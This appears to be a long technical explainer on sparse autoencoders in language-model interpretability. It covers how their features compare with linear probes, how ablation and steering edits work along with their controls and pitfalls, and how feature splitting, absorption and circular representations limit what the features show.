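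The prompts used eight different objects, and one of them was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys (93%) but on only 19 of the other 255 (7%). This suggested a neat explanation, in which the word activates a feature for encryption and the feature disrupts the model's choice of name. Three further tests gave it little support:

- Removing the feature's contribution on the 45 prompts didn't help. The number of correct answers went from three to two.
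- A classifier trained on the original activations predicted failure with an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the top 100 features and 0.839 for feature 17491 alone.
- In five runs with different random prompts, the model failed on 75–93% of the prompts with keys every time, but feature 17491 came first only once.

The search still found a stable group of features, but the order within the group was mostly noise. The features that ranked first in the other four runs were all among the top five in the original run, with nearly the same d.

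Pooling probably helped feature 17491 rank first. In a prompt ending "gave the keys to", the last three tokens include "keys", so any feature that responds to that word will separate these prompts from the rest. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi left out the prompts with keys, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5, but the test was also much less sensitive because only 19 failures remained.

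The failures may be less strange than they seem, because the scoring counts any first word other than the right name as wrong. For example, "gave the keys to the driver" would be a failure even if the model had not confused the two people. Researchers could check whether it had by reading its answers, without using an SAE. But the audit did lead quickly to a flaw in the test, which was that researchers had treated the eight objects as interchangeable. The main run took about 20 minutes on a laptop.

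### Comparison with ordinary probes

For a known concept, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activation x. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested whether SAEs help someone who already has good ordinary methods. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUC on test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and once with SAE-based classifiers added. With plenty of training data, the second procedure picked an SAE-based classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and its average test AUC was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone.

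Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no meaningful improvement when the training data were poor, though a classifier with readable features to choose from might be expected to have less to learn. They tested training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, sets in which only 5% of examples belonged to one class, and sets with up to half the labels flipped. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAEs often did worse than logistic regression.

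One likely reason is that a probe on x can use any direction, including those that end up in the reconstruction error, while a classifier on z can use only the information the SAE kept. Consistent with this, SAEs with a higher L0 made better classifiers. Width mattered little, and newer types of SAE were not significantly better than older ones.

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a more practical problem. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well SAEs and linear probes detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. The SAEs did worse than the linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. Partly because of this, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that year.

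A single SAE feature can be a weak detector even for the concept in its own label. Balasubramanian and Feizi took ten concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and scored each text by the feature's highest coefficient, which gave an average AUC of 0.70. Their language model agent also wrote 25 sentences per concept, in matched versions with and without the concept, and used the difference between the average activations as a direction, which scored 0.89. However, the test assumes the label is correct, so a feature with an inaccurate label scores lower even if it tracks something else perfectly.

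### Why other studies favour autoencoders

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report much better results. They also used Gemma Scope SAEs without retraining them, on tasks such as detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They summed each feature's coefficients over all tokens, replaced the sum with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on these values for all the features. This classifier usually beat both a word-frequency classifier and a linear probe. On toxic text in several languages, it reached an F1 of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for the probe.

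But the probe had only the last token's activation, while the SAE classifier had information from every token. Kantamneni and colleagues show how much this can matter. With only the last token, SAEs beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, on a sample of 60 datasets. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary methods also had access to every token.

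For this fairer comparison, they used an attention probe, which learns two directions. One sets how much weight each token gets, and the other gives each token's score for the concept. Taking the maximum of each of the n numbers in x across tokens is a weaker baseline, because those numbers have no individual meaning. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, an earlier Anthropic study that slightly favoured SAEs had used this baseline. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared in their own work once they found a strong baseline.

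Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both studies tried it, and that the studies also differ in tasks, feature selection and type of classifier. Only an experiment that changes one of these at a time could show which matters most. Gallifant and colleagues' own results are mixed. When they trained on one language and tested on another, classifiers with only 10 to 50 selected features had a higher average score but a lower best score than the classifier with all the features.

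A classifier that uses every feature may be accurate, but its 16,000 or 131,000 weights are too many for someone to check. For a known concept with labelled examples, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe.

### Searching for concepts nobody has named

All these comparisons begin with a concept that someone has already chosen. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this is the wrong test. They accept that SAEs may be worse at detecting or steering known concepts, but argue that they are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones, such as the biases behind a model's decisions or the details in medical notes that predict a patient's health.

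One such use is generating hypotheses. The user fits a sparse model that predicts an outcome from the features, reads the labels of the features the model selects, and treats each label as a hypothesis to test on new data. According to Balasubramanian and Feizi, Movva and colleagues took this approach with SAEs trained separately for each dataset, so their work supports the general idea more than it supports using a released SAE.

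In the GPT-2 audit, the original activations predicted failure as well as the features did. The features were more useful for discovery because the top feature's label pointed to the word "keys", which a list of 768 weights wouldn't have done. Counting failures by object would also have identified the word, but only if someone had thought to do it.

Ordinary probes can also reveal unexpected patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most to punctuation, the same flaw that the SAE feature had exposed. They still see advantages in SAEs, because labels and example texts are already available and because an SAE can separate several independent patterns that a probe combines into one direction.

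They also used an SAE to look for labelling errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the label were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 labels, 25% were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. The feature did better than a probe on the mislabelled sentences, but this comparison favours any classifier that follows the original labels less closely. Random guessing would get half of those sentences right, while a classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would get none. They found that the probe also picked out mislabelled sentences.

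The Qwen team used features to compare whole datasets. They recorded which features were active on the last token of each question in a benchmark (a standard test for language models) and treated the combined set as a description of what the benchmark covers. They compared MATH, a set of competition problems, with GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. MATH activated 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activated only 10% of MATH's features. The team suggests that a test suite containing MATH could drop GSM8K. Part of the difference may come from benchmark size, because more questions will activate more features even if they are no more varied.

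They also estimated how redundant each benchmark is, meaning how few of its questions are enough to rank models correctly. The estimate is high when a small sample of questions activates most of the benchmark's features. Across 17 benchmarks, the estimate had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured by testing 26 versions of a model. Comparing it with a simpler measure, such as how much the questions' wording overlaps, would show whether the SAE is needed.

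Researchers can also use features to find what a dataset lacks. The Qwen team looked for safety-related features in Qwen3 8B that a set of safety training examples never activated, then had a language model write new examples from those features' descriptions. They kept only the examples that activated the intended feature, so the 99.7% coverage they report is largely a result of this filtering. Better evidence comes from the model's behaviour, as training on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic examples gave safety results close to those from 120,000 ordinary ones.

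Direct tests of discovery are still rare, and SAEs haven't always done well in them. Balasubramanian and Feizi used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The task was to identify the word, or something closely related, from a model's activations. A method that gave a language model the labels of the most distinctive SAE features succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 73% for their agent, which searches stored activations, and 80% for an activation oracle. The SAE method depends on the labels as well as the features, so better labels might narrow the gap.

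## Testing features by removing or adding them

A feature can track a concept perfectly without influencing what the model writes. To test whether it has an influence, researchers change the feature's coefficient while the model runs and see how the output changes. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story, using released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

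### An edit that keeps the reconstruction error

An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and the reconstruction error:

x = b_dec + W_dec z + r

If a researcher replaces z with an edited vector z′ and keeps everything else, the new activation is

x′ = b_dec + W_dec z′ + r

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes both b_dec and r, which leaves

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

When only feature j changes, this becomes x′ = x + (z′_j − z_j) d_j. The edit moves the activation along the decoder direction d_j by the amount the coefficient changed.

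Decoding z′ without adding r back gives a different result:

b_dec + W_dec z′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z) − r

This also removes the error, which can be much larger than the intended change. In the earlier steering-vector example, the error was about 45 units long, while removing a feature with a coefficient of 10 and a decoder direction of length 1 should move the activation by only 10 units.

A null edit, where z′ = z, shows the problem most clearly. The error-preserving formula returns x, so the model behaves normally. Decoding alone returns x̂, which raises the loss by the full splice loss even though no feature has changed. Subtracting the splice loss from the result is only a rough correction, because later layers may respond differently to the same edit when the activation already contains reconstruction error.

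This mistake is easy to make with standard tools. Neither of the two ablation examples in the SAELens guide keeps the error. One removes the ten largest features from every token, including the first, and passes on only the decoded result.

### Choosing the new coefficient

The common edits differ only in the value they give to z′_j:

| Edit | New coefficient | Change to the activation |
|---|---|---|
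| Zero ablation | 0 | −z_j d_j |
| Mean ablation | The feature's average, z̄_j | (z̄_j − z_j) d_j |
| Resampling | The coefficient from another text, z*_j | (z*_j − z_j) d_j |
| Clamping | A fixed value, c | (c − z_j) d_j |
| Steering | z_j + α | α d_j |

Zero ablation suits a sparse feature because the feature's coefficient is usually zero. Mean ablation gives nearly the same result, since the mean is also close to zero. For example, a feature that is active on 1% of tokens, with an average coefficient of 20 when active, has an overall mean of 0.2. The choice matters more for a feature that is active almost everywhere, because activations without it may never occur in normal use. Resampling the coefficient from other text ensures that the feature does take that value, though the value may not fit the rest of the current text.

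Clamping and steering both strengthen a feature, but clamping accounts for the existing coefficient. With c = 100, clamping adds 60 units on a token where the coefficient is already 40, and 100 units where the feature is inactive. Steering with α = 100 adds 100 units in both cases. *Qwen-Scope* describes steering, with a negative α to suppress a feature. A negative α can also push the feature's contribution below zero, which the SAE can't represent with that feature.

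A large edit along one direction can look like a change to several features. In the earlier example with two dimensions and three features, adding 3d_3 to an activation of zero gives (1.8, 2.4). Encoding this vector with a threshold of 1.7 makes all three features active, with coefficients of 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The researcher meant to add only feature 3, but later layers receive a vector that also points partly along the other two directions. Strong edits can also combine features that never occur together in real text. It is therefore worth trying a range of strengths, including some within the feature's normal range.

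### Selecting features for narrativity

Liu and colleagues define narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5. Agency is how far a text centres on particular characters, event sequencing is how clearly one event follows another, and world building is how easily a reader can imagine the setting. They took their texts from NarraDetect, a collection of short passages in 18 genres, such as fairy tales, memoirs and legal documents. People had rated 394 of the passages. Three language models rated another 13,530, and their ratings agreed well with the human ones.

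The researchers averaged each feature's coefficients over all the tokens in each passage except the start token. They kept every feature whose average had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity across the 13,530 passages. This left 695 features in GPT-2, 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, or between 0.1% and 0.6% of each model's features. They set aside the human-rated passages for testing.

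This cutoff favours common features. Even a feature that is active only in the most narrative passages and ranks them perfectly must be active in about 9% of all passages to reach a correlation of 0.5. A rare feature for something specific to stories, such as a villain's entrance, can't pass.

Genre is also a confound, since any feature that separates fiction from legal prose will correlate with narrativity. When Liu and colleagues compared passages only with others of the same genre, the selected features had a median correlation with narrativity of 0.27–0.29. The correlation was 0.42–0.45 for history writing, where narrativity varies widely, and about 0.2 for fables, which are nearly all highly narrative. The features therefore track narrativity within genres too, but much less closely than the 0.5 cutoff suggests.

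Likewise, only some of the Neuronpedia labels fit the property that the feature correlates with. A Gemma feature labelled "sentences containing significant chronological or sequential events" had a correlation of 0.71 with event sequencing. But one labelled "punctuation and sentence endings" had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity, and the other two models had similar punctuation features. A possible explanation is that stories have shorter sentences than legal texts and academic abstracts, and so more full stops.

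Liu and colleagues also assigned each feature to the rating it correlated with most, then tested whether a classifier could predict that rating from the feature's label alone. Averaged over the three categories, the classifier's F1 score was 0.53–0.58, compared with 0.33 for chance. The labels therefore contain some information about the kind of narrative property each feature correlates with, although many describe only grammar.

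### Controls for an ablation

Removing more than a thousand features is likely to affect a model whatever they stand for. To attribute the effect to narrativity, a researcher has to rule out other explanations:

- A null edit should leave the output unchanged.
- Removing a random set of the same number of features shows how much damage to expect from any set of that size.
- Moving the activation by the same distance in a random direction shows whether the direction matters or only the size of the edit.
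- Off-target tasks, which shouldn't depend on the concept, show whether the edit has made the model worse at everything.
- Leaving the first token untouched avoids disturbing its massive activation.

Lamsiyah and colleagues advise choosing controls to suit the claim, not from a fixed checklist. For example, an edit that also harms an unrelated task may still have a real effect on the intended task, but the effect is less specific to that task.

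Liu and colleagues didn't ablate features at the first token. They subtracted the features' contributions directly from the activation x, which preserves the SAE's reconstruction error, and they compared each ablation with ablations of ten random feature sets of the same size. They acknowledge that the random sets didn't match the selected features in layer or magnitude.

This matters a lot for sparse features, because removing an inactive feature does nothing. Fewer than 0.2% of the features in Llama's SAEs are active on a typical token, so a random set of 1,211 features will include only one or two active ones. A random set will include about one active feature in GPT-2 and around 15 in Gemma, whose SAEs are less sparse and whose selected set is larger. The selected features are probably active much more often than random ones, since the correlation cutoff excludes rarely active features.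 Random sets of equal size may therefore remove far less from the activation, especially in Llama.

### What removing the narrativity features changed

Liu and colleagues first measured prediction loss on the 394 human-rated passages. Removing the selected features raised the loss more for texts with higher narrativity. The rank correlation between the increase and narrativity was 0.83 in GPT-2, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.84 in Llama, compared with 0.01–0.07 for the random sets.

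Part of this pattern follows from how they chose the features. The coefficients of the selected features rise with narrativity, and ablation subtracts each feature's coefficient times its direction, z_j d_j, so the edit is larger for stories. Subtracting a random direction of the same length from each token would probably also damage stories more than other text. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the correlation depends on the features' directions.

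Liu and colleagues also removed individual neurons selected by the same rule, which gave a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.65 in the other two models, so the result wasn't unique to SAE features either.

The second test used text that the models wrote themselves. Liu and colleagues wrote 450 pairs of prompts, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". They left out GPT-2, which couldn't write coherently enough, and had two other language models rate the results. The table shows the average change after removing features:

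| Model and features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, selected | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma, random | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama, selected | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Llama, random | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

These drops are large on a five-point scale, and larger than those from removing neurons. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which ablation had produced each story. In 78 pairs, at least two of them found the story from the random ablation more narrative.

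Removing the features could also lower the score by breaking the model, and Llama sometimes replied only that it didn't know what to write. But the score fell by a similar amount when Liu and colleagues excluded prompts that led to very short or repetitive outputs. The example texts also suggest a change of genre rather than a general breakdown. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the normal Llama described riding to the shop, swerving to avoid a car and falling off. With its agency features removed, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to list the steps.

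However, the three groups of features didn't each control a separate rating. In Llama's stories, removing the agency group lowered the event-sequencing rating by 2.02, while removing the event group lowered it by 1.59. Removing the world-building group lowered the world-building rating by 0.44, less than it lowered the event-sequencing rating. The groups in Llama contain almost the same number of features, so their size doesn't explain this. Their features may differ in how often and how strongly they are active.

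Finally, Liu and colleagues ran standard benchmarks, mostly to see whether the features matter beyond storytelling. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the change for random sets in brackets:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | Choosing the right ending for a story | −11.6 (−2.6) | −7.1 (−0.7) |
| CosmosQA | Inferring unstated facts from personal stories | −6.2 (−3.4) | −2.0 (−0.4) |
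| OpenBookQA | Elementary science (off-target) | −0.5 (−3.1) | −0.5 (−0.2) |
| TruthfulQA | Preferring truth to common misconceptions | +3.4 (+0.6) | +2.9 (+0.5) |
| FaithDial | Preferring replies supported by a source | −3.2 (−1.2) | −0.4 (+0.3) |
| BEGIN | Preferring replies supported by a source | +0.1 (−0.4) | +0.3 (−0.2) |

Scores fell most on the story tasks and hardly at all on the science task, as expected if the features are specific to narrative. Gemma also got worse at story endings in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, although the researchers had found the features using English texts. Llama showed no clear effect in those languages. The researchers used the last three benchmarks to test a theory that models make things up partly by filling gaps with a plausible story. If so, removing narrative features should improve all three scores, but the scores moved in different directions.

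The study provides good evidence that the selected features, taken together, help Gemma and Llama write stories and choose their endings. It provides little evidence about any single feature, because Liu and colleagues removed whole sets across all layers. It also doesn't show whether the features respond to narrative itself or only to its surface signs. If many of the features detect sentence endings, removing only those and then only the others would show which group causes the drop.

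### Estimating many ablations at once

Testing features one at a time takes a lot of compute because each coefficient removed requires a separate run of the model. A 20-token prompt in Gemma 2 2B has about 80 active features per token in each of 26 layers, so testing them all would take about 41,600 runs.

Gradients give an estimate of all these effects from a single run. Let M be a number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". For a small enough change,

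change in M ≈ (z′_j − z_j) · (∇_x M · d_j)

where ∇_x M is the gradient of M with respect to the activation, meaning how fast M changes as each of the n numbers in x changes. One backward pass through the model gives this gradient at every layer and token. The rest is a dot product for each feature. If the gradient has a dot product of 0.1 with d_j and the coefficient is 20, removing the feature should lower M by about 2.

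The estimate can be badly wrong when the change isn't small. Suppose M is the probability of a word, and a single feature raises the word's log-odds from 0 to 7. Removing the feature would reduce the probability from 99.9% to 50%. But the gradient is nearly zero at 99.9%, so the formula predicts a drop of only 0.6 percentage points. Averaging the gradient over several points between the old and new coefficients corrects this, but each point needs another run. A reasonable compromise is to use gradients to make a shortlist, then measure the effect of removing each feature on it.

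The same calculation can connect features to each other. If M is the coefficient of a feature in layer 18, the formula estimates how much each feature in layer 12 contributes to it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses features linked in this way to explain particular behaviours. Earlier circuits consisted mostly of attention heads or neurons, which are harder to interpret because many are polysemantic. The paper's circuits also include the reconstruction errors as separate nodes, so a reader can see when an important part of the computation passes through something the SAEs missed.

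Marks and colleagues also applied this in a method called SHIFT. A person looks at the features a classifier relies on and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task. This improved the classifier's performance on new data. SHIFT is useful for dealing with a confound when all the available training examples contain it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an arrow between two features in a circuit diagram may mean that the features tend to be active together, that they have similar directions, that a gradient estimate links them, or that the link has passed a test by direct intervention. Only this last test confirms that changing the first feature changes the second.

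### Steering benchmarks

Adding a feature is a demanding test, since the model has to write fluently about the concept and still do what the user asked. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods on this task in *AxBench*. They took concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They then steered the model toward each concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

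The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them pulls it down. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive and did worse than even difference-in-means, a simple steering vector made by subtracting average activations.

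AxBench tests an SAE feature together with its label. If the label is wrong, the feature can get a low score even if it steers the model well towards a different concept. Difference-in-means doesn't have this problem because it uses a training set of 144 examples generated for the concept. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about choosing a feature by its Neuronpedia label and amplifying it, but it doesn't show that the dictionary lacks good steering directions.

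Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the choice of features is the main problem. Researchers usually choose features by the text that activates them, but a feature that detects a word may not make the model talk about it. This is the same difference as the one between input and output labels. For example, when Arad and colleagues strengthened a feature that is active on the word "primary", the model kept repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". They propose an output score for how strongly a feature affects what the model writes, which takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept. A feature with a score of 0.81 gave coherent text at a suitable strength.

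Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the output score as one step in selecting features for Gemma 2 9B. They replaced automatic labels with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each tag, they looked for features active mainly on posts with that tag. They then dropped features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. They chose the steering strength separately for each match.

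With this process, SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still scored below prompting. The comparison favours the SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts to suit the best available features, whereas AxBench tested the other methods on concepts that were not chosen to suit them. The result shows that some features steer well, but a user may not be able to find one for a given concept.

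The features with the best statistical scores also aren't always the best for steering, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports across several tasks and steering methods. The paper finds that features pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours to the selection may help. One likely reason is feature splitting, which leaves a top-ranked feature with only part of the concept. The top features in importance rankings based on ablation can also change with the SAE's random initialization.

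### What the language-steering gap isolates

Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, report an even larger gap between SAEs and simpler methods. They tried to make the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. The benchmark has 70 questions in 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for answers in the right language and one for relevance to the question.

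Difference-in-means on the residual stream scored 84.5 on average. The SAE version, which takes the difference between the average coefficients in two languages and adds it to z, scored 42.3. Telling the model in English which language to use scored 67.7. (Prompting did better than difference-in-means on Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model with no released SAEs, so the ranking depends on the model.)

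This appears to directly test what the SAE adds or loses. The ordinary vector equals the decoded SAE version plus the average difference in reconstruction error, as with the steering vectors made from pairs of prompts. If the SAE has no features for some aspect of Japanese, the SAE version leaves that aspect out. Comparing the two vectors at the same layer and length would show how much this matters.

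In the published comparison, the residual version edits layer 20 and the SAE version edits layer 25, because Gurgurov and colleagues chose the setting for each method separately. An SAE was available for layer 20, so they could have compared both methods there. The two edits may also differ in length. Both have a listed strength of 5, but the residual version moves x by exactly 5 units, while the SAE version changes z by 5 units. How far that moves x depends on the lengths and overlap of the decoder directions. The text of *CLaS-Bench* also gives 15 as the best strength for the SAE version, which doesn't match the list of settings.

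The SAE version may have done worse partly because its edit was too weak. Its answers were in the right language only 29.5% of the time, compared with 83.5% for the residual version, but their relevance was closer, at 74.3% against 85.5%. An edit that is too weak would leave the model answering sensibly in the wrong language. The SAE version also scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese and 11.3 for Vietnamese, which would fit the researchers' suggestion that the SAE's training text didn't cover all the languages well.

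Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest reconstruction error as an explanation. Their edit adds the error r back, so damage from replacing x with x̂ can't be the cause. But the steering vector could still be missing language information that ends up in the error.

### Why a successful edit can mislead

Even a well-controlled edit shows only what happens when someone changes the activation. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such an edit can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. They studied activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one text's run into another's. Copying only the part along a direction v of length 1 gives

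x_B′ = x_B + v (v · (x_A − x_B))

Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an activation of three numbers. Text A gives (2, 0, 1) and text B gives (0, 0, 0). The model's output is the second number plus the third, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The third number causes the whole difference. The first also differs between the texts, but later layers don't use it. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for both texts.

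Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, so that patching along v leaves the third number unchanged. The patch changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1, the same as for A. The edit takes the difference between the texts in the first number and adds half of it to the second number, which affects the output. The model never transfers this difference to the second number by itself.

An SAE feature could pass both kinds of test in the same way. Suppose its encoder and decoder directions are both v and it has no bias. Its coefficient is √2 for A and 0 for B, so it separates the two texts. Adding √2 v to B's activation raises the output from 0 to 1. Removing the feature from A's activation leaves (1, −1, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Both changes match the prediction, even though the third number alone determines the output in the model's normal computation.

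In this small example, changing the numbers one at a time reveals the problem. Copying the first or second number from A to B has no effect, while copying the third raises the output to 1. Real activations don't come with their useful parts separated, so researchers have to look for other signs. One warning sign is an edit that works only by moving the activation outside its normal range. Here, removing the feature sets the second number to −1, a value it never takes in either text. Researchers can also check whether the edit changes the same later features that normally differ between the two texts.

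The example doesn't show that SAE features usually behave like this. It matters when someone uses a successful edit to explain why the model gave its original answer, but not when they only want to control the output, because a feature can be useful for steering however it affects the output.

### Why a null result can mislead too

Suppose two features both indicate a plural subject, and the model writes "are" if either is active. Removing only one leaves the verb unchanged because the other is enough, but removing both changes it. Testing them one at a time would therefore suggest that the model uses neither, and a gradient estimate could be wrong in the same way.

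This kind of redundancy is likely in an SAE because feature splitting can spread one concept over several features. The same information may also be present at other tokens, or a later layer may recompute it from information the edit didn't remove. Removing a group of features across several layers, as Liu and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but it disrupts the model more broadly and reveals less about each feature.

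Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test of GPT-2 small has the same weakness. Removing feature 17491 alone didn't improve the model's answers, but other features separated failures from successes almost as well, and any of them could have maintained the effect. It would be a better test of whether the group causes the failures to remove all these features together and compare the result with that of an equally large edit in random directions.

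## Whether the features are the model's own units

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately using features that are not the language model's own units. Training favours any set of directions that gives low error with few active features, and the model may compute with a different set. Someone who only wants a working classifier can ignore this difference, but it matters for any claim that a model relies on its "deception feature".

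### Splitting and combining concepts

The mildest mismatch is splitting, in which several features divide a concept that a person would treat as one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with one feature for tokens starting with "l" and another for tokens starting with "L". They predicted a token's first letter from the best single feature, then the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an added feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs. Splitting does little harm if the user finds all the parts, and some users will prefer the finer division.

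A large dictionary can also merge concepts that the model keeps apart. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes with six independent directions. An SAE with six features uses two to rebuild the activation for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination of colour and shape, so it uses only one feature. Both rebuild every activation perfectly, but the second is sparser, so training favours it even though the model has six units.

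In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example to explain what they found in SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2 small. They first added features from a 1,536-feature SAE to a 768-feature one, one at a time. The 657 features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE, including one for "make sure", tended to reduce its error because they captured something it had missed. More similar features tended to increase the error because the SAE then represented the same thing twice.

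They then trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE instead of on activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 smaller pieces. The pieces of the "Albert Einstein" feature included scientists, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The pieces also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs about the size of the meta-SAE.

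Leask and colleagues conclude that features in large SAEs can often be divided further, and that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of features. The evidence that features are divisible is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The pieces explain only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. Two directions can also share a component even if the model doesn't build either one from parts. The practical advice to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task still holds.

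### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, which leaves a concept's features easy to find. With absorption, a feature appears to detect a concept reliably but stays inactive on some of the cases it should cover.

Feature absorption arises when one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE could activate two features on it, one for the word and one for the letter. It can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature inactive. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature.

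Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. Concept A was present in 25% of activations, and concept B in 5%, always together with A. Separate features for A and B would give an average of 0.30 active features per activation. If B's feature absorbs A's direction, A's feature is active only in the 20% of activations that contain A without B, and the average falls to 0.25. A penalty on coefficient size also favours absorption. With decoder directions of length 1, the combined feature needs a coefficient of √2 where two separate features would need 1 each, so the average sum of coefficients falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The trained SAE learned the absorbing solution. When A and B occurred independently, it learned one clean feature for each.

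The same thing happens in Gemma Scope. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 detects tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it is inactive and feature 1085 is active instead. The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. Its coefficient on "short" is about five times as large as feature 6510's usually is, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's direction. Chanin and colleagues found that removing feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing only the part of the feature left after subtracting the probe's direction had no significant effect.

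To measure absorption more widely, they looked for tokens where a probe recognised the first letter but none of the SAE's features for that letter were active. They counted a token as a case of absorption if another feature, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The method probably undercounts, because it misses cases where the letter feature is only weakened or where several features share the absorbed direction. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues extend the measurement to both cases. The original method also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to a later token.

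First letters are convenient for studying absorption because every token has a known correct answer. Nobody has shown how often absorption affects concepts such as deception, but the same incentive applies wherever one concept implies another. A general "fraud" feature might be inactive on phishing emails because a separate phishing feature is active instead. Removing the general feature would then change nothing on those emails, and someone could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent fraud there. A user with labelled examples can check for absorption by finding tokens that a probe classifies correctly but the feature misses, then looking at which other features are active on them.

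### Concepts that form circles and curves

Splitting and absorption can occur even if every concept has its own direction, and some concepts may not have one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calculations such as finding the day two days after Monday.

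Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 in a plane. Two axes would describe every point, but SAE coefficients usually can't be negative, so an SAE could use four features, one each for right, left, up and down. Sunday, at (1, 0), would need one of them, and Monday, at (0.62, 0.78), would need two. Rotating all four directions by the same angle would work just as well. The SAE could also use seven features, one per day, with only one active at a time. All of these dictionaries reconstruct the days exactly, but none has a feature for the weekly cycle.

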